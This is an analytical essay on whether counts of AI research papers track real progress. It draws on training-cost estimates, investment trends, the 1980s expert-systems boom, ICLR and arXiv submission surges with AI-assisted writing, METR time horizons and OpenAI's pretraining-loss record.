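Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. At 35% and $1.50 it costs $3.6 million, and at 15% and $3 it costs $16.9 million. All these values lie within the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible, so estimates for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

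MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training costs. Without that model's family, the share would be about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. For all three companies, the cost of a finished model is a poor measure of the cost of the research behind it.

Spending can also rise without any increase in research. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that each employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month. For 5,300 employees, that would be more than $6 billion a year. If competition for researchers doubled their pay, spending on them would double even if no one new were hired. Higher prices can also raise spending on computing when supply is short. According to Sacra, Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it bought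 $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

### Whether funding leads or follows progress

Investors react to results. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, the company reported annualized revenue of $47 billion, and The Philadelphia Inquirer linked the deal to surging demand for Anthropic's Claude models. Private investment in generative AI more than tripled in 2025, after two years in which products such as ChatGPT had attracted a mass market. On this evidence, funding is a delayed measure of progress.

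On the other hand, if better models require more computing, spending on it should give some warning of progress, because developers must usually pay for the chips they need for experiments and training before a model exists. Denain and Wu allowed for this delay by matching each company's research spending to the models it released three months later. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

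Both effects are probably real, and they reinforce each other. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the computing that goes into the next models. Because funding and progress rise together, one cannot tell from their growth alone which came first.

Corporate investment in AI fell by 30% in 2022 and by another 21% in 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. Total investment did not predict these advances, nor did it rise in response to them by the end of 2023. Our World in Data points out that interest rates and investors' general mood can change the total for reasons unrelated to AI. No obvious slowdown in AI followed the fall, most likely because the leading laboratories kept increasing their spending while investors cut back elsewhere.

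Comparisons between countries also suggest that investment is an imperfect measure of momentum. China received about one twenty-third as much private AI investment as the United States in 2025, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish competitive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Laboratories that follow the leaders can skip many failed experiments because they can learn what works from published papers and the leaders' products. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research computing as OpenAI had.

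Denain and Wu tested this explanation. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. This is true of MiniMax but not Z.ai, and three companies are too few for a firm conclusion. But if the explanation is right, a follower's progress partly reflects others' spending.

### The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

An earlier investment boom in AI ended badly. It centred on expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of "if–then" rules. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the components for customers' orders, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Other large companies set up their own AI groups. Start-ups such as Symbolics sold them Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers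 used.

Governments also invested in AI. Japan started its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the US military's research agency responded the following year with the Strategic Computing Initiative. AAAI's conference, first held in 1980, drew several thousand people by the mid-1980s, many of them from companies looking for products or staff.

The funding figures did not reflect the limits of the methods. Experts found it hard to put everything they knew into rules. A system with thousands of rules was expensive to maintain and could fail badly on cases its developers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. Companies closed their AI groups and government funding shrank, a downturn of the kind researchers call an AI winter. By the early 1990s, attendance at the AAAI conference had fallen by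 more than half.

Attendance and funding both rose and fell with the industry, so in this case neither was an independent check on the other. Both accurately reflected the activity of the time, which included useful work such as XCON, but they were misleading about where AI was heading. Anyone who judged the field by investment would have overlooked neural networks, from which today's systems descend. The first full NeurIPS conference took place the same year the Lisp machine market failed, and its papers belonged to this line of research, which attracted little commercial money.

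### How today's boom compares

Those who expect another collapse point to how much more AI companies have promised to spend than customers have promised to pay them. Anthropic had about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, according to Sacra, but only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to record. Its customers pay mostly by usage and can cut back quickly, and five of them provide a quarter of its revenue. Ortutay reported that lenders feared AI companies had borrowed too much without a clear path to profit, and that the sector's need for cash had drawn comparisons with the nineteenth-century American railway boom.

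Suppliers add to the risk when they invest in their customers. If demand weakened, a cloud company could lose both a customer's payments and the value of its shares in that customer at the same time, just as sales of Lisp machines and corporate AI budgets fell together in the 1980s.

The main evidence against a repeat is sales. Epoch AI estimates that revenue has grown 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold a year at Anthropic since each company's annual revenue first reached $1 billion. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. A language model can also do many kinds of work, whereas each expert system needed its own rules. Anthropic's commitments are less alarming because they are spread over time, with $69.8 billion due within a year and about half the total due after 2030. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments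 and available credit before the share offering.

The sales figures make today's boom much stronger than the earlier one, but they do not guarantee that it will last. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. The commitments become dangerous only if growth slows much further before most of the payments fall due.

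A collapse in investment would probably damage research more now than it did in 1987, when neural-network researchers could continue with university salaries and ordinary computers. The leading laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, and a company that lost its investors or customers would have to cut back. Existing data centres would remain, however, and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply.

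## More authors, more papers per author, and papers written with AI

Investors' money pays for researchers and computers, but a paper count also depends on how many papers each researcher joins and how many people share each paper. An identity connects these numbers:

papers = active authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

Active authors are people with at least one paper in the count that year. Multiplying the number of active authors by the average number of papers per author gives the total number of names on all the papers. Dividing that total by the average number of names per paper gives the number of papers.

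*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) counted more than 13,000 different authors at NeurIPS 2023, whose main track had about 3,200 papers. If papers averaged five authors, which is an assumption, each author appeared on about 1.25 papers on average. The table starts from rounded versions of these figures.

| Case | Active authors | Papers per author | Authors per paper | Papers |
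|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13,000 | 1.25 | 5 | 3,250 |
| More people | 26,000 | 1.25 | 5 | 6,500 |
| Each author joins more papers | 13,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 6,500 |
| Smaller teams | 13,000 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6,500 |
| More names on the same papers | 13,000 | 2.5 | 10 | 3,250 |

The same 13,000 people can therefore produce twice as many papers, and the total alone would not show whether the workforce or its output per person had doubled. If researchers merely add colleagues' names to their papers, their publication lists grow without any increase in the number of papers, so a rise in papers per author is not, on its own, evidence of more research.

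With continuous growth rates, the multiplication becomes a sum:

g(papers) = g(authors) + g(papers per author) − g(authors per paper)

Price's idea that the literature grows with the workforce requires the last two terms to cancel, which they would if both averages stayed constant or rose at the same rate. AI tools could upset that balance by letting the same people write more papers.

### Prolific authors

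Azad and Banu collected 87,137 papers that 11 leading AI conferences published from 2014 to 2023. The numbers of papers and authors both rose at nearly every conference, so at least part of the growth in papers came from more people writing them. At NeurIPS 2023, over 250 authors, about 2% of the total, had five or more papers each. One researcher's name appeared on more than 80 papers across the 11 conferences in 2023.

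A person with 80 papers in a year most likely runs a large group whose students and staff do most of the work. Many of those papers would exist even if that person were not an author. Prolific authors also account for a small share of the names on papers. If 250 people at NeurIPS had six papers each, they would account for 1,500 of roughly 16,000 names, or 9%.

Azad and Banu report that 1% of authors contributed to more than half the papers at the 2023 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which is harder to accept. If CVPR had about four times as many authors as papers, as NeurIPS did, the people in that 1% would need to average 12 or 13 papers each without sharing any. That seems too many, since even the most prolific CVPR authors had only a little over 20.

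The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) was the exception to the general growth. It limits each author to eight submissions a year, and its numbers of papers and authors have been stable in recent years. Azad and Banu attribute this stability to the limit. The limit probably explains why prolific authors contributed to less than 3% of IJCAI's recent papers, but it explains the stable total less well, because a cap that affects a few people does not stop thousands of others from submitting. The organisers may also have kept the programme to a fixed size, as NeurIPS seems to have done in the late 1990s, or growing numbers of authors may have preferred other conferences.

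### How much AI raises a researcher's output

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best estimate of AI's effect on papers per author. It is based on 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

To find papers written with AI, researchers measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. They counted an abstract from after ChatGPT's release as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was close enough to that of the rewritten versions.

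Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper that crossed this threshold. They then compared the change in the author's monthly output after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rise was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. This pattern would make sense if AI mainly saves time on writing, which takes longer in a second language.

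The effect on the total number of papers also depends on how many authors adopt AI. If team sizes stay the same, the percentage increase in papers equals the share of authors who adopt AI multiplied by the percentage increase in each adopter's output. If half of authors adopted it and their output rose by the arXiv estimate of 36%, the total would rise by 18%. That would be a one-time increase spread over the years of adoption, much smaller than the growth of the leading machine learning conferences.

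But these estimates may not apply to AI research, because Kusumegi and colleagues excluded its core subfields to avoid confusing the effect of AI tools with the field's own boom. They also caution that they did not show that using AI caused researchers to write more. Researchers may take up AI because they are about to write more, and someone who writes more papers has more chances for one to cross the detector's threshold. The detector misses people who heavily edit the AI's text, and it cannot identify which co-author used AI. The data end in June 2024, before AI agents could write code and run experiments for hours, so the effect today is probably larger.

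### Good writing as a sign of good research

Editors and reviewers have long used the quality of the writing as a quick, unreliable clue to the quality of the work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested the clue with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 51, while one with 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores 16. They reversed the sign so that a higher number meant more complex writing. They measured quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

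More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference followed the same pattern.

Publication by mid-2024 is a rough test of quality, because some good papers took longer than that to get through review. The ICLR scores are stronger evidence because they do not have this weakness, and they also concern machine learning itself. Reviewers with many submissions can no longer use fluent writing to decide which ones deserve attention, and the number of submissions is growing faster than ever.

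### ICLR's submissions since 2024

ICLR has reported the steepest rise of the major machine learning conferences. The table's figure for 2024 is the number of papers that Kusumegi and colleagues analysed, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the official fact sheet from ICLR (2026). Authors submit in the autumn before each conference, so the 2027 papers arrived in September 2026.

| Conference | Submissions | Growth in a year | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
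|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,243 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 60% | 3,704 | 32% |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 68% | 5,357 | 27% |
| 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) | about 207% | – | – |

Other totals differ by at most 1.5%, which hardly affects the growth rates. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* lists 11,672 submissions for 2025 and 19,814 for 2026, while the official 2026 figure includes only valid submissions in the correct format.

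The 2027 figure is much less certain. Hiemstra (2026) gave it in a social media post on 8 October, with a screenshot of a post by Denny Zhou. Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. The description of the screenshot gives 55,972 as the number for 2026, nearly three times the official figure. This is probably the running total for 2013 to 2026, which would fit Zhou's claim and a 2027 figure of about 60,000.

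ICLR had not posted an official total on its blog by 24 November. The 60,000 may also be a count of abstracts rather than full papers. Abstracts were due on 18 September and papers on 25 September, and some authors who register an abstract never finish the paper. Both deadlines had passed by the time of the posts, but a tally made in October could still include abandoned abstracts. Even if a third of the 60,000 were abstracts without papers, the remaining 40,000 would be twice the number for 2026.

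Taken at face value, growth from 19,525 to 60,000 in one year gives g = 1.12, or a doubling every seven and a half months. The number of trained machine learning researchers cannot have grown that fast. Most of the increase must come from more papers per author, from people new to the field, or from work that would previously have gone elsewhere or not been written.

### Submissions without a qualified reviewer

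ICLR asks authors to review one another's papers. According to its account of its new policies, about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the programme committee, the pool of reviewers. About 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors who submitted several such papers.

ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without full review (desk rejection) and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. According to the chairs, many of the papers clearly contained poor or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent and earned a place at the conference.

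These percentages are hard to reconcile with the official totals. Twenty percent of 19,525 is about 3,900 papers, and a quarter of those is about 980, but ICLR's retrospective lists only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. The chairs' figures are rounded and may include papers that ICLR removed before it counted valid submissions. Taken literally, the chairs' figures imply that ICLR accepted about one in nine papers with no author on the committee, or roughly 450.

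Papers from outsiders explain only part of the growth. Without them, ICLR 2026 would still have had about 15,600 submissions, 35% more than the 2025 total, which included such papers. The chairs note that much of machine learning's growth came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research, citing a chart by Kim, Lee and Lee from ICML 2025.

For 2027, ICLR introduced two limits. Each person may be an author of at most 20 submissions, and at most one of those may have no author who is eligible to review, meaning one who has published at a major machine learning venue. If someone exceeds a limit, ICLR rejects the surplus papers at random.

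Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the limit of 20 in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The one-paper limit should matter more, because many outsiders had submitted several papers. Submissions apparently tripled despite these limits, which suggests that very large numbers of new authors arrived, established authors submitted far more, or both.

### Whether conferences can review everything

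The ICLR chairs argue that a field of constant size eventually has enough qualified reviewers, but a fast-growing one has more newcomers than experts. Their figures support this, with submissions rising by 68% from 2025 to 2026 and the number of reviewers by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. ICLR doubled its area chairs to 1,634 in the same year.

For the 2026 conference, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each and about four for each paper that went to review. At the same rates, 60,000 papers would need about 240,000 reviews and 57,000 reviewers. The 2027 rules require at least one eligible author of each paper to review three papers. If each author registers for only one paper, that falls short of four reviews per submission. Submissions from newcomers increase the number of reviews needed without adding reviewers.

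Hiemstra calls the number of submissions "crazy" and rejects AI reviewing as a solution. He suggests that conferences could invite speakers instead of selecting papers. That would solve the reviewing problem, but the number of papers would then reflect only how many people the organisers invited.

The number of accepted papers already depends increasingly on how many a conference chooses to accept, so the same underlying research could produce very different totals. ICLR was due to announce its 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026. If it accepts 27% of 60,000 submissions, it will publish about 16,000 papers, three times the 2026 total. If it accepts only as many papers as in 2026, the acceptance rate will fall to 9%.

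### Papers their authors cannot explain

A paper that nobody understands, including its authors, raises the paper count without advancing the field. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) looked for such papers among ten submissions headed for desk rejection. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, invited their authors to discuss the work. TMLR reported in September 2026 that most could not answer basic or technical questions about it.

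The questions were easy for anyone who had done the research. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interviews, gives examples: what problem the paper addresses, what a symbol stands for, and which part of the main text supports a claim in the abstract.

An editor already expected to reject these ten papers, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of such papers in the journal, let alone the field. Without interviews about accepted papers, it is also hard to know how many honest researchers would have stumbled on some of the technical questions. But nerves are an unlikely reason for failing to explain one's own symbols. The interviews do establish that some submissions have authors only in name.

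Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, searched for papers whose own text describes their results as invented. He listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten papers on arXiv that contained such statements or blank placeholders. One submission describes all its values as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with actual outputs. Shah checked each case by hand and left out ambiguous ones.

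Twenty papers would be only one in 3,000 of the reported submissions. The true number of papers with invented results must be higher, because a search like this finds only papers whose authors carelessly left the admission in. Shah also warns that the statements do not show whether anyone used AI or meant to deceive.

Invented references are another sign of careless AI use. ICLR used software to extract the references from every 2026 submission and check them against bibliographic databases and web searches. The software often flagged genuine references, such as papers whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged submission. ICLR rejected the papers that were confirmed to contain invented references. It had also found possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, which AI makes easy to produce.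 Such versions inflate the number of papers even if the original research is sound.

In June 2026, TMLR responded to its rapid growth by introducing annual quotas for each author. In August, it gave clear writing more weight in its acceptance criteria. If fluent prose no longer indicates good research, the August change may help readers more than it helps editors identify weak papers.

### arXiv's monthly totals and its limit

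Preprints face fewer obstacles than conference papers, so one would expect AI to raise their number at least as quickly. arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, about double the monthly number two years earlier, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions therefore grew by about 41% a year. The previous doubling that Lampo and colleagues recorded took almost ten years, from January 2008 to December 2017.

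The announcement described an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the decision has intensified the debate over how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output.

Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Most of the 4.4% increase came from October's extra day, as submissions per day rose by only 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to judge the limit, since the total might have risen more without it.

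The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and most papers have several authors who could submit them. A group of five could still submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Only people who work alone or post papers for a whole laboratory would need to change their habits much.

arXiv's total covers physics, mathematics and many other subjects, so it does not measure AI research. Its rapid growth is still useful evidence. If AI tools are increasing output across the sciences, some of the recent rise in AI papers would have happened even without growing interest in AI as a subject.

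### The case for AI-assisted research

Many researchers think the surge is partly good. In its call for papers, ICLR welcomes the newcomers whom better AI tools have brought to the field. Its leaders also describe remarkable growth in high-quality research, which they credit to coding assistants, advances in theory, better research infrastructure and closer work with other sciences. A project that took a year may now take half as long. ICLR asks experienced researchers to spend the time they save on more ambitious work, which it calls "slow science", instead of submitting twice as many papers.

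AI can also improve papers that people would have written anyway. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comments on drafts before submission. In a survey after its use at ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results reported that it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of its comments.

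The survey has obvious weaknesses, since authors chose whether to use the tool and whether to respond, and the announcement's writers include the Google staff who run the tool. But the reported changes are specific and required real work from the authors, which makes them more convincing than general praise. Paper counts don't measure these improvements, because a paper with a corrected proof still counts as one paper.

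Kusumegi and colleagues found another benefit in the works that researchers cite. After adopting AI, researchers were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. Contrary to some critics' expectations, their citations did not become more concentrated on famous papers. Broader reading may not lead to better research, but it suggests that AI users do more than produce text.

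*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 25% to 50% of economics working papers by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers had grown substantially but unevenly, and submissions to journals and conferences had risen less, so widespread use of AI does not always multiply papers. The effect may be larger in machine learning, where AI agents can write the code and run many of the experiments, whereas an economist may spend years obtaining data.

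The evidence shows that AI has helped good researchers do more and has made it easy for others to submit papers they do not understand. A raw count of papers includes work from both groups, and there is no reliable estimate of their relative size.

### Comparing counts before and after 2025

Submission totals from before 2025 are not comparable with later ones as measures of research effort. Until recently, almost every submission took somebody weeks or months of work, so the count was a fairly stable measure of effort. AI has reduced that work by different amounts for different kinds of paper. It is therefore no longer safe to assume, as Price did, that the mix of important and minor papers stays roughly constant.

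The change was gradual, so any dividing line is partly arbitrary. AI-assisted writing spread from 2023, and ICLR submissions already grew by 60% for the 2025 conference. Papers submitted in autumn 2025 belong to a transition period, and those from autumn 2026 should start a new series. A single growth curve through all four ICLR figures would give average growth of 102% a year from 2024 to 2027, which matches neither the earlier years nor the last one.

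Review scores are hard to use to adjust for quality because of a break between 2025 and 2026. Paper Copilot's average score for ICLR submissions fell from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026. The average for accepted papers fell even further, from 6.43 to 5.39, so reviewers may have used the scale differently. ICLR had also reset all the 2026 scores to what they were before authors replied to reviews, after somebody leaked the names of authors and reviewers. Replies often persuade reviewers to raise their scores, so the fall is poor evidence that the papers were worse.

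Accepted papers remain easier to compare across years than submissions because reviewers reject much of the weakest work. At ICLR, accepted papers grew by 45% in 2026, while submissions grew by 68%. NeurIPS papers rose by 49% that year, but this does not necessarily mean there was 49% more research.

Quotas will also distort the later figures. A paper refused by one venue may go to another, so submissions to ICLR could fall while those to a conference without quotas rise. On arXiv, a prolific author can hold a third paper until the following month, which lowers one monthly total and raises the next. A fall in submissions after a venue introduces a quota is therefore weak evidence that research has slowed.

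The quotas also change who appears as an author. Newcomers who want to submit several papers to ICLR can add an experienced researcher to each one. The chairs acknowledge that their rule encourages this practice, known as gift authorship. The number of papers would stay the same, but authors per paper would rise. Four newcomers who wrote four papers together could instead each submit one alone, which would reduce authors per paper. Both responses would distort the data that analysts need to separate growth in the number of researchers from growth in output.

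ICLR's one-paper limit will also weaken even if the rule stays the same. A newcomer who has a paper accepted at a listed venue becomes eligible to review and can submit up to 20 papers the next year. The more newcomers the conferences accept in 2027, the fewer people the limit will apply to in 2028, and that alone could increase submissions.

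## Whether more papers mean faster progress

Even without these distortions, a paper count would measure only how much researchers publish, and AI systems might improve faster or slower than the number of papers grows. Testing whether more papers mean faster progress requires a record of what the systems could do in the same years.

### Measuring what AI systems can do

The best-known record is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit organisation, tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it also pays skilled professionals to attempt them and times their work. Its analysts then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

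p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work. It is also an average. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

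METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days on average measured from 2019, every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The old set was unreliable above 16 hours. Combining the 320-minute figure with the 27-hour one would give a doubling time of about five months, but results from different sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

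The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in results for 228 tasks and 26 models that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2024, but it cannot explain the later growth, because the best models had reached an hour by early 2025.

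METR's main tasks also suit current models, because software can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and those three mostly tested programming and mathematics. Judgment seems to be improving less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

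### Papers and capability since 2022

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The table lists the best score by the end of each year alongside the counts of papers and notable models. Its last column gives the longest time horizon among the METR results above.

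| Year | AI papers | NeurIPS papers | Notable models | Best index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 203,000 | about 2,700 | 91 | 118.6 | – |
| 2023 | about 243,000 | about 3,200 | 119 | 125.8 | 3.6 minutes |
| 2024 | 257,890 | 4,035 | 98 | 142.3 | – |
| 2025 | – | 5,290 | 95 | 154.0 | 5.3 hours |
| 2026 | – | 7,896 | – | – | 27 hours |

The number of AI papers grew by 19.7% in 2023 but only 6.3% in 2024, and the number of notable models fell by 18%. Yet the best index score rose by 16 points in 2024, more than twice its rise in 2023. These yearly gains are rough estimates, because GPT-4's true score could be anywhere from about 115 to 133. But Epoch AI's analysis of the whole series also shows the best score rising almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before.

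The number of notable models fell again in 2025 while capability kept rising. Epoch AI chooses these models by hand and keeps adding older ones, so the recent totals may still grow. Even a complete count would give small and large advances equal weight, as a count of papers does.

A model released in 2024 may depend on papers from 2017 as well as 2023, and some papers published in 2024 will affect models that do not exist yet. Comparing papers and progress in the same years therefore cannot show that slower growth in papers helps progress. Nobody knows the typical delay between a paper and its effect, and it probably differs from one idea to another, so shifting one series by a few years would not solve the problem.

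The size of the gap is also hard to quantify. Paper counts can be compared as ratios, but a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Time horizons have a true zero, but as Fithian's result shows, equal multiples of time do not represent equal improvements. One can say that capability began to improve faster while growth in papers slowed, but not how many times faster capability grew than the number of papers.

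### Why two rising curves prove little

Over a decade or more, both papers and capability rose strongly, and a chart of the two can look like proof of a connection. But any two quantities that grow at steady rates will appear closely related. Suppose the number of AI papers P grows at a continuous rate g and the time horizon H at a rate h. Then

ln H = constant + (h/g) × ln P

whatever the reason for the growth. AI papers grew at a rate of 0.084 from 2013 to 2024, and a doubling every 3.6 months is a rate of 2.31, so h/g is about 27.5. Taken literally, publishing 1% more papers would lengthen the time horizon by 31%. The formula would work just as well if P were the number of people at NeurIPS, or the number of cafés in a growing city.

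A better test would check whether years with unusually many new papers for the trend come before years of unusually fast improvement for the trend, as they should if papers drive progress. AI has too short a record of comparable data for this. The AI Index changed its method with the 2025 edition, the time horizon series begins in 2019, and AI-written papers have recently made the counts harder to compare.

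Even a link that passed this test might not mean that papers cause progress. Investors' money pays for both the researchers who write papers and the computers that train better models. Progress can also lead to more papers. The number of papers on generative AI rose by 162% in 2024, after ChatGPT and its rivals gave researchers something new to study.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has released a second kind of evidence. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

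L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

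Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The change is large, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year and only a few models.

Paper counts show no similar slowdown before 2026. The number of NeurIPS papers grew by about a fifth or more every year from 2022 to 2025. But the loss of OpenAI's models probably fell little between GPT-4 and early 2026, because at the slower rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years.

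In 2026 papers and progress did speed up together, and the number of NeurIPS papers rose by 49%. But researchers submitted those papers in May, three months after the break in the loss series, so the papers are unlikely to have caused it. AI tools may have contributed to both, by making papers quicker to write and by helping OpenAI's researchers.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power it had not yet used. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but it fits the slow improvement before the jump. If it is right, even a perfect yearly count of OpenAI's research would have failed to match its loss curve, because the research came long before the models that used it.

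The two measures of capability also diverged. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose about ninetyfold while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 probably came from that stage. A paper count that closely tracked one measure would have been a bad guide to the other.

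### Large fields and established ideas

More papers could slow a field down. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that when papers multiply, readers and reviewers have less time for each one and rely more on work they already know. New ideas also compete for attention, so a promising one may never get enough. Chu and Evans examined about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them.

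Their results fit the argument. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. Larger fields also had more stable rankings of their 50 most-cited papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

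Chu and Evans also used a measure of whether a paper replaces earlier work or adds to it, called the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score, D, is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later researchers stop citing them and D approaches 1. If they keep citing the paper and its references together, D approaches −1. A paper with F = 30, B = 20 and R = 50 scores 0.10. Chu and Evans estimated that 49% of papers have a positive score in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in a field with 100,000.

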